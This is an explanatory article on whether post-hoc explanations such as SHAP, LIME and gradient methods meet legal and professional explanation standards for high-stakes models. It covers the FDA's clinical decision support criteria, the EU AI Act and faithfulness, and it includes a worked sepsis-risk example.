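# Whether post-hoc explanations meet the explanation standards for high-stakes model outputs

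## Explanation standards, post-hoc explanations and the people who use them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, produced by a separate step after the model has been trained. Hospitals, lenders, employers and courts use statistical and machine-learning models to help decide who gets urgent treatment, a loan, an interview or bail, and laws and professional rules often require that somebody can explain the result. Many of these models are too complex for a person to interpret, so the organisations that run them rely on post-hoc explanations. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations satisfy the rules or only appear to.

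A small study of heart specialists shows how the two can come apart. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about one patient, for whom a model had worked out the risk of a sudden worsening from seven blood values. With the score came a bar chart of how far each value had pushed the risk up or down. The chart came from SHAP, which along with LIME is among the most widely used methods for giving each input a share in an output. One cardiologist admitted to not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another approved of the chart because its longest bar belonged to the blood marker that a heart doctor would look at anyway: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Twelve of the fifteen ranked it first among three kinds of explanation, and nine spoke well of what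 it told them about the model's accuracy. Yet Haas and colleagues had built the model from only 173 laboratory records, and they state plainly that it is not fit for clinical use. A bar chart of one patient's blood values carries no sign of that. (The interviews recorded what the specialists thought of the chart. They did not test whether it led to better decisions.)

### Models, outputs and explanations

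A model takes in facts about a case and returns an output, which may be a probability, a category, a rank or text. An output is not yet a decision. In the heart study's prototype, a risk above 67% raises an alert by default, and the cardiologist then decides whether to ring the patient, change a drug or do nothing. An explanation of the output may therefore leave the decision unexplained, which matters a lot when a patient or an applicant wants to object to that decision.

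Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a model too complicated for anyone to understand and for one that its owner keeps secret. Disclosing a secret model would let people understand it only if it were simple. An interpretable model has a form simple enough that people can follow how it reaches each output. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested again from three if-then rules about age and past offences. No single test determines whether a model is interpretable. For tabular data, using a small number of variables may be enough, while elsewhere designers settle for a looser constraint, such as requiring that the predicted risk never falls as a certain factor rises. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting a designer's claim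 that a model is interpretable without verifying it. Researchers once thought that attention weights, which set how much a language-processing model draws on each word, showed how the model reasons, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one case, like the chart for the heart patient. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by ranking inputs by their importance across all patients. Neither can replace the other. If a global ranking puts blood lactate first, a doctor still does not know why this patient scored 83%. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a review, found 64 studies that reported some explanation method, most often SHAP, and these studies usually produced a global ranking.

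Standards that concern individual decisions need local explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, describe the two common forms. An attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. A bank might express this by saying that an applicant's low income counted towards refusal. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result, such as an income 10,000 euros higher. Neither necessarily shows how the bank's model treats income in general, though both may seem to. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave on other cases that the output alone leaves open.

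### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The cardiologist who recognised the longest bar was judging plausibility, and clinical experience is little help in judging faithfulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anybody who understood the model well enough to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would not need the explanation.

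An explanation can also be useful without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights meaningful words at random when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. These highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers, but people would do better with them than without them, because silly-looking highlights go with wrong answers.

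An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe the model. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record without using race directly. Both inputs correlate with race in every dataset that Rudin had worked with, so a second, simpler model could match most of the predictions with a rule about race. A defendant who asked for the reason would then be told it was because they were black. That explanation accurately summarizes a pattern in the predictions but misstates how the model computed them. The opposite error is at least as worrying. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) observe in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* that an unfaithful explanation in a legal setting can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case of all may be a judge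 who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

Researchers disagree about how faithful an explanation must be. Rudin argues that an explanation which agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and that a reader who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust any of the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies, so every method will fail somewhere, and they prefer to measure faithfulness by degree for a given task or region of cases. These positions are closer than they sound, because a graded measure helps the reader of a single explanation only if somebody can say how it applies to that case, which is Rudin's concern. Researchers also have no settled way to measure faithfulness. They cannot observe a complex model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with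 Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

### Who gives an explanation and who gets it

Four parties matter to nearly every standard: the developer, who builds the model; the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or bank; the reviewer, who checks or acts on the output; and the affected person, whom the decision is about. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) uses a very similar list of developers, deployers, users and affected parties. Some schemes are longer. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue that calling a system interpretable means little without saying for whom, and they also include the people whose data was used in training and the auditors, regulators or lawyers who examine a system.

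In medicine, the explanation goes to an expert reviewer. One test in US law on clinical software is whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network used at two emergency departments in San Diego. It monitors patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and alerts the nurse who opens the patient's chart, showing the risk and the model's "top reasons". The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. After the hospitals introduced the alert, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with a statistical projection of 11.4% without it. The study was not randomised, and every alert included reasons, so the result cannot show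 whether the reasons contributed anything. The patient has no part in this exchange, but Tomsett and colleagues list both doctor and patient among those who decide with such a system's help, because the doctor uses its advice to weigh the treatment options and the patient makes the final decision.

In credit, by contrast, the lender owes the applicant an explanation, usually as a short notice of reasons, and the employee who deals with the applicant may simply pass on the result.

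In hiring and in the courts, often neither the reviewer nor the affected person receives an adequate explanation. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of re-arrest, is secret. According to Rudin, it does not consider the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know this. A defendant's lawyers may be able to examine the matter on appeal, but job applicants seldom have a similar opportunity.

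These differences go along with different interests. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, note that a physician has a legal duty to act for the patient, while the person who processes a job, loan or housing application has a much weaker duty to the applicant. Companies have reason to make explanations useful to the professionals who use their systems, but little reason to make them useful to the people affected by the decisions. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the party that supplies the explanation expects the recipient to use it against them. Decisions about loans, jobs, university places and bail are adversarial. Medicine is only partly cooperative, because insurers also use opaque models to refuse cover for treatment, as Mansi and colleagues mention.

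Most explanation methods reached organisations as tools for engineers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports that when organisations were asked who used explanations, they most often named the engineers who had trained the model and wanted to find faults in it. Explanations have since come into use in patient care. But a loan applicant who receives an explanation by letter cannot change an input and rerun the model, as an engineer can.

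### Three demands on an explanation

Some standards require that the reviewer can check the output, some that the affected person learns the true reasons for the decision, and some that the affected person can contest it. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so the later sections assess the methods against each requirement separately.

An explanation can help users check an output, which means deciding whether to act on it. If the chart for the heart patient gave most of the weight to a potassium reading that the doctor knew was a laboratory error, the doctor would be right to disregard the score. The chart does not help with faults that come from training the model on too few patients. Users also have a lot of checking to do, because even a good system is often wrong. Earlier testing of the San Diego model, at the sensitivity its developers chose, suggested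 that only about one alert in five would be correct.

The reviewer also has to check the output, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, can make them less likely to do so. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring tools, takes up an older definition that distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong suggestion. The concept comes from research on aviation and healthcare and predates modern machine learning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points to evidence that highly accurate automation makes the bias worse, so clinicians are less able to catch the remaining failures. Some participants in such experiments followed the system even after opening information that showed it was wrong. Training and prompts to verify have done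 little to reduce the bias. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, time pressure and heavy workloads add to the concern, and both are common in hospitals.

An explanation may itself add to the bias. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, which proposes showing emergency staff this kind of chart, cautions that clinicians can read SHAP output as a definitive justification for a prediction.

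An affected person who wants to learn the true reasons for a decision needs a faithful explanation above all. The imaginary highlighting system would help a reviewer spot wrong answers, but it would mislead an applicant who asked why the bank had said no. The applicant would also struggle to notice, because they see only one case, while a reviewer sees many and may learn when the explanations are wrong. Bordt and colleagues argue that a single decision usually has several possible post-hoc explanations, which leaves a lender free to choose the one that suits it.

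Contesting a decision takes more than knowing the reasons for it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts the decision and wants to know what to change to do better next time, which a counterfactual explanation suits, while someone contesting it believes it was wrong and needs evidence. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This odd result suggests that the model makes errors somewhere near her case, but it does not show that the bank should have given her the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues name three things that might: equally good models that give conflicting predictions about her, a mistake in the bank's data on her, or further facts about her that would overturn the result.

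Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes the same point with a loan applicant who is told she was refused for a short credit history and high debts. These reasons may well be true, but she cannot verify the figures or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least partial access to evidence had won 101 of 109, and those without any had won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that selection almost certainly explains much of this gap. The classification also weakens the comparison, because Stewart did it alone and, in borderline cases, counted challengers as having access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is also a mark of a strong case. In one of the successful cases, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won a settlement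 from iTutorGroup because a comparison of outputs across applicants showed that its software was filtering out people over 55. An explanation of any one rejection could easily have left out that pattern.

A decision is even harder to contest when a human reviewer makes the final call. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes that the affected person must then also understand how the reviewer used the model's recommendation, which an explanation of the model does not cover. The paper also notes that information other than explanations, such as how uncertain the model was about the case, can help someone argue that a decision should be overturned.

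## The clinical standard: a clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation

US law has an explanation standard for software that advises clinicians, but it is a condition for exemption from regulation rather than a duty. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that fails this test is still legal, but it counts as a medical device, and its maker must follow the FDA's device rules, which may require clearance or approval before sale. The FDA can clear a tool even if clinicians cannot review the basis for its recommendations, as long as the evidence shows that it is safe and effective.

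### The four criteria

The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, the maker must intend the software:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines;
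3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
4. to enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. Anything that analyses medical images is therefore a device, whatever explanation it gives. Adding a saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels behind an output, doesn't change the legal status of a program that looks for tumours in a scan. The FDA's guidance on the criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), applies the same rule to heart tracings and genetic sequences. Software that advises patients or their carers is also a device, however clear it is. The standard considers only the reviewer's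 understanding, and it benefits the affected person only by making their doctor better informed.

The law also depends on what the maker intends. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, the law professors Evans and Ossorio (2018) point out that a maker does not have to succeed in explaining anything to doctors. In practice, a maker's own statements usually determine what a product is for, even when the maker knows that people use it differently. A company might escape regulation just by printing "verify independently" on the label. However, Evans and Ossorio find that the FDA need not believe the maker if nobody could possibly use the product as the maker says. The agency could therefore reject a claim of reviewability by showing that the software is too opaque for its intended users. To do so, it would need a way to tell opaque software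 from reviewable software, and in 2018 it had published none for machine learning.

Congress allowed the government to bring excluded software back under device regulation if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first publish a proposed order and take comments for at least 30 days. In making the finding, it must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of a recommendation, which depends on what clinicians can do in practice.

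### What the FDA counts as the basis

The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026. It is not binding, and makers may take another approach if it enables a clinician to review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance recommends providing four kinds of information. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, the intended user and the patient population. It should list the inputs and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be. It should also describe how the maker developed and validated the algorithm: the general approach, the data, and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the tool suits their own patients. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and "knowns/unknowns", such as a missing or corrupted value.

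Most of this information is the same for every patient, so a maker could print it in a manual. Only the last item concerns the particular case. "Basis" in the FDA's sense thus covers mainly sources, data and evidence. The agency treats a view of the software's logic as an aid to review, and has loosened its wording on this point. It previously asked for a summary of "the logic or methods relied upon", but now asks for a summary of the general approach, which "could include" the logic. The FDA does not prescribe SHAP, LIME or any other attribution method. It does say that makers should give clinicians enough background on the underlying sources, even if the software is complex or its workings are a trade secret.

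In an FDA example on end-stage kidney disease, the software takes a patient's diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the medical record and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. Its labelling identifies the users and patients, and the users have enough time and training to understand the guidelines. The labelling also names the inputs and sets quality requirements so that the software can extract the right data. It describes how the maker developed and validated the algorithm and identifies the guidelines used, which report the studies behind them. Alongside the options, the software shows the clinician how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria for each treatment and whether any expected input was missing.

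A kidney specialist could check every step of that. If the software listed a treatment because of a certain laboratory value, the specialist could look up the guideline and compare its criterion with the patient's result. The review is independent because the rule exists outside the software. Evans and Ossorio distinguish this sort of software, which applies established knowledge, from software that infers new knowledge from patient data, for instance by learning which patients do well after intensive care. A clinician can't check a learned pattern in the same way because there is no published rule to compare it with.

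The example in the guidance that most resembles a learned model fails the standard. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The label states its purpose, users and patient population, and the decision is not urgent, but the software still fails for three reasons. The maker does not adequately disclose which facts the software takes from the record or the report. Clinicians cannot find out whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. They also have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

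That last complaint is the closest the FDA comes to asking for an attribution. It is hard to know how much it contributed to the agency's conclusion, which rests on the three failings "taken together". The complaint could also refer to either the variables that mattered for this patient, which would require a local explanation, or those that matter in general, which a manual could list.

Other examples focus on sources and evidence. A tool that ranks depression treatments from a database of clinical studies fails because it gives users neither the full study reports nor the names of the studies that best match the patient. A tool that suggests follow-up options for chronic lung disease from a patient's age and daily step count passes. It includes a plain-language summary of how the algorithm uses these two inputs, shows the patient's figures beside those of similar people in the database,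 and warns of problems such as days without step data. This information helps a clinician judge a particular output, although none of it is an attribution.

### Why urgent tools fail

One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a clinician. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from two FDA officials, lists two failings. The alert gives a specific diagnostic output, so it does more than support a decision. It also serves a time-critical decision, which the FDA links to automation bias because a clinician who must act at once has too little time to consider other information and becomes more likely to go along with the software.

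The sepsis alert in the San Diego emergency departments fits this description closely. It showed nurses the model's top reasons, but better reasons would not have moved it out of the device category, because the problem is a lack of time. (Models that hospitals build for themselves raise a further dispute. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA. Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, which in his view should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left alone.)

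Faruq and Deoras give several pairs of tools that differ mainly in urgency. Software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside device regulation in practice, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Similarly, a tool that chooses a care pathway for chronic low back pain can fall outside regulation, but one for back pain after an accident cannot. The two tools in each pair could have identical models and explanations.

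### What changed from 2022, and what critics said

The FDA published drafts in 2017 and 2019 before issuing its first final guidance in September 2022. In that guidance, it interpreted "recommendations" to mean that software should offer a list of options. It treated software that gave a single answer or a risk score as directing the clinician rather than supporting them. It also held that no tool for urgent decisions could count as mere support.

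The CDS Coalition, whose members include makers of clinical decision support software, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance. MedTech Dive reports that the coalition wanted the agency to allow single recommendations and to stop treating urgency as automatically decisive. According to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*, the coalition accused the FDA of making an "end run around" the Cures Act. Evans also filed a petition that year, arguing that the guidance infringed physicians' freedom of speech, according to Medtech Insight's *CDS Final Guidance Infringes On Free Speech, Professor Says*. Others found the added clarity helpful, including the Mayo Clinic and Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, MedTech Dive reports.

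In the 2026 revision, the FDA still thinks that a specific output fails the support criterion. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. Its examples include some risk scores, such as the cardiovascular one. The review criterion therefore matters far more than it did under the 2022 guidance, when a risk model failed whether or not a clinician could review its basis. Now a clinician's ability to review that basis can determine whether the FDA oversees the model.

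The FDA's treatment of urgency has changed little. The agency moved it from the support criterion to the review criterion, and reissued the guidance three weeks later partly to delete leftover references. The law firm Covington concludes that the overall approach is the same, and complains that the FDA still has not said when a decision becomes time-critical or when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Covington also notes that the guidance newly emphasizes putting the most useful information first and avoiding overload, which may be hard to combine with full disclosure when an algorithm is complex.

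*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, criticizes the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper published by an aeronautics institute. That evidence is thin, but research on electronic prescribing provides better support because it has found the same tendency among clinicians.

Covington's most important criticism is that the guidance does not address AI, although the FDA had announced it as a step forward for AI. This is slightly unfair, because the agency lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches that a maker might summarise. But it does not explain how to make a learned model reviewable, a gap that Evans and Ossorio also found in the first draft. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating devices that use generative AI, a separate matter discussed later with explanations written by language models.

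### Two readings of "basis"

Suppose a company builds a neural network that uses the same inputs as the FDA's cardiovascular example: weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The network returns a high risk for a patient with failing kidneys. BNP also rises in kidney disease, so the doctor has reason to doubt the result.

On one reading of the statute, the clinician must be able to check the sources. The company lists the four inputs, describes its training data, publishes its validation results and admits that the studies included few people with kidney disease. The output also shows that part of the smoking history is missing. The clinician can reasonably decide from this information that the score is a poor guide for this patient. No one has explained how the network combined the four inputs, but this reading does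 not require an explanation.

On the other reading, the clinician must be able to follow how this model reached its score. The same documents are not enough for that, because the clinician cannot tell whether BNP produced the high score or years of smoking would have produced it anyway. A SHAP chart would help only if it were faithful to the model, and even then it would not show the steps that led to the score. An interpretable model, such as a short table of points for each risk factor, would meet the standard on both readings without a separate explanation.

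The FDA's practice favours the first reading. The agency refers to "underlying sources", most of what it recommends is general information about the product, and the tools it accepts are based on guidelines, studies or comparisons that a clinician can look up. The complaint about key variables in the mammogram example is weak evidence against this reading.

The statute's wording supports the second reading more than the FDA does. It refers to the basis for the software's recommendations, and Congress did not want clinicians to rely primarily on those recommendations for an individual patient. A doctor who accepts a score because the model did well in a validation study is still relying on the model, which is what Congress hoped to avoid. Evans and Ossorio read the law similarly. They say the maker must intend the software to explain its rationale so that a clinician could "understand, interrogate,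 and possibly reject" it. The CDS Coalition took a similar line when it wanted less regulation. RAPS reports that it argued the law exempts transparent products that let physicians see how the software reached its decision, an argument that might work against developers of neural networks.

The second reading also has a problem, because it is unclear what following a model's reasoning would involve. Evans and Ossorio ask whether an explanation may use 50 variables, or 10, or 5, and whether it needs a plausible causal mechanism or only a well-described statistical association. They imagine an algorithm that finds that cancer patients with green cars outlive those with red ones. The explanation "because the car is green" would be faithful to the algorithm, but a doctor could not use it. Other predictions may depend on many small, interacting influences that no short list of factors can explain.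 One solution they suggest is to set definitions aside and ask a panel of doctors whether a tool's output makes sense to them. That would test the output's plausibility to doctors rather than its faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

So a maker who follows the FDA's approach can probably satisfy the review criterion for a black-box model by providing good documentation and useful facts about the patient. An attribution could supply the key variables but is not essential. If the stricter reading is right, the answer depends on whether attributions are faithful and help clinicians catch wrong recommendations, which are both empirical questions.

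Once software falls outside device regulation, a doctor may lawfully rely on it as the main basis for a decision, even though its maker avoided regulation by intending that doctors not use it that way. Evans and Ossorio warn that the doctor would then generally be liable for injuries. They also worry about the opposite error. If the FDA treats all but the simplest tools as unexplainable, makers of complex ones will have little reason to spend money on making them easier to understand.

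### Disclosure through health-record software

Clinicians have also been able to get information about predictive tools through federal software certification rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health-record software, and Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to show its users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs.

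This resembles the FDA's list and, like that list, it leaves out how the model reached a particular output. But it also applies to sepsis alerts, so it does not depend on whether the clinician has time for a review. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that developers owe the information only for tools they supply as part of the certified software.

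ONC is now abolishing the requirement, which it calls the AI "model card". When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The final rule of October 2026 removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. It still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication on 28 October, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026 the requirement is therefore still formally in force, but only for a few more weeks. After that, a maker who wants to avoid device regulation will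 still have a reason to disclose much the same facts, but the certification rules will no longer require it.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act makes transparency to users a duty for every system it classes as high-risk, whereas US law makes it a condition for avoiding oversight. Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it.

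"Interpret its output" is ambiguous in the same way as "review the basis", because it could mean knowing how far to trust a score or knowing what produced it. Article 14 mentions available interpretation tools as something to take into account, which supports post-hoc explanations more than the FDA's guidance does, but the Act does not prescribe a method either. When decisions are urgent, the FDA treats a lack of time to review as a reason to regulate the software as a device, whereas the AI Act still requires the provider of a high-risk system to make human oversight effective. Both articles serve the people who use a system, and Article 86 separately covers explanations for the people affected by its decisions.

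## How attribution methods compute an explanation

Attribution methods aim to identify the inputs that mattered for one output, but they define "mattered" differently. LIME fits a small, readable model to the black-box model's outputs on inputs similar to the case being explained. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over every possible order of adding the inputs. Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input. LIME and the general form of SHAP require only the ability to run the model, whereas gradient methods require access to a neural network's internals.

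### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* A model that no simple rule describes everywhere may still behave simply near one case, and LIME approximates it there. It works in five steps:

1. The user divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
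2. The program makes many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts switched off. It removes words and greys out patches.
3. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy that lacks one word counts for more than a copy that lacks ten.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from a small number of parts.

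LIME uses the coefficients of a linear model as the attribution. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' illustrations, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

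Here $f$ is the black-box model, $x$ is the case, $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy kept. The squared term measures how far the output of the simple model $g$ is from the black-box output. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and case grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it shrinks. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of parts in the explanation, because people can't take in hundreds of coefficients.

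Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge two weaknesses in their method. First, the parts chosen for the explanation may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain that. Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear model will fit it well. The program can measure the fit on the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users the result, which would warn a reviewer about some bad explanations.

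### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It relies on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In SHAP the inputs are the participants and the model's output is what they produce together. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

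- $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $|F|$ is how many there are.
- $S$ is any group of inputs that does not include $i$, including the empty group. The sum runs over all such groups.
- $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.
- $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ is the change in the output when $i$ joins the group.
- The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when someone adds the inputs in random order. (An exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.)

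The result is the average change that $i$ makes, taken over all possible orders.

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three properties. Local accuracy means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a starting value. Missingness means that an input absent from the case gets a share of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other inputs, that input's share does not fall. They prove that, among attributions that add up separate shares, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME also adds up separate shares, but with its usual weights it can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

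The theorem picks out one way to divide the credit, but only once somebody has defined $v(S)$. Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so the user has to decide what "only these inputs are known" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this is often the most consequential choice in the calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates the risk of sepsis from two signs, high blood lactate and low blood pressure:

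| High lactate | Low blood pressure | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% |
| yes | no | 20% |
| no | yes | 30% |
| yes | yes | 70% |

A patient has high lactate and low blood pressure, and the baseline is a patient with neither. SHAP averages each sign's effect on the predicted risk over the two orders in which the signs can be added. Lactate raises the risk by 10 points if added first (from 10% to 20%) and by 40 points if added second (from 30% to 70%), so its SHAP value is 25 points. Low blood pressure adds 20 points if added first and 50 if added second, so its value is 35. The two values sum to 60 points, the full rise from 10% to 70%.

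The SHAP values are correct, but they don't show how the model combines the two signs. High lactate alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 20. The other 30 points arise only when a patient has both signs, and SHAP splits them evenly, 15 to each. A second model could give 10%, 35%, 45% and 70% for the same four patients. In that model, high lactate always adds 25 points and low blood pressure always adds 35, with no interaction. Its SHAP chart for our patient is identical, so a doctor could not tell from the chart which model had produced it. Yet for a patient with high lactate alone, the first model gives 20% and the second gives 35%.

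Some measures, such as the Shapley-Taylor index that Sarpong and Commey describe, score interactions separately. These scores make the explanation much longer, because seven blood values form 21 pairs and 24 loan variables form 276.

### Gradients and saliency maps

A model's gradient is a set of slopes, one for each input, that measure how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly. Software can compute all of a neural network's slopes in a single backward pass, so this kind of attribution takes the least computation. For an image, there is a slope for every pixel, and a program can draw the slopes as a saliency map.

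Suppose the sepsis model also accepts intermediate values, with $L$ (lactate) and $P$ (blood pressure) running from 0 (normal) to 1 (this patient's level). Let the risk in percent be $10+10L+20P+30LP$, which reproduces the four outputs in the table. At the patient's values, the slope is 40 for lactate and 50 for blood pressure. These sum to 90, although the risk rises by only 60 points in total, because each slope measures the effect of one sign while the other is fully present, so both include the 30-point interaction.

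Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out a worse problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, so it gives no credit to the only input that produced the output. Network outputs often flatten like this when a prediction is close to certain.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case:

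$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, often an all-black image, and $\alpha$ moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The method multiplies each input's average slope by the input's change from baseline to case. In the sepsis model, the slope for lactate rises steadily from 10 to 40 along the line, so lactate gets 25. The same calculation gives blood pressure 35. The values again sum to the full 60-point rise, as they must under this method.

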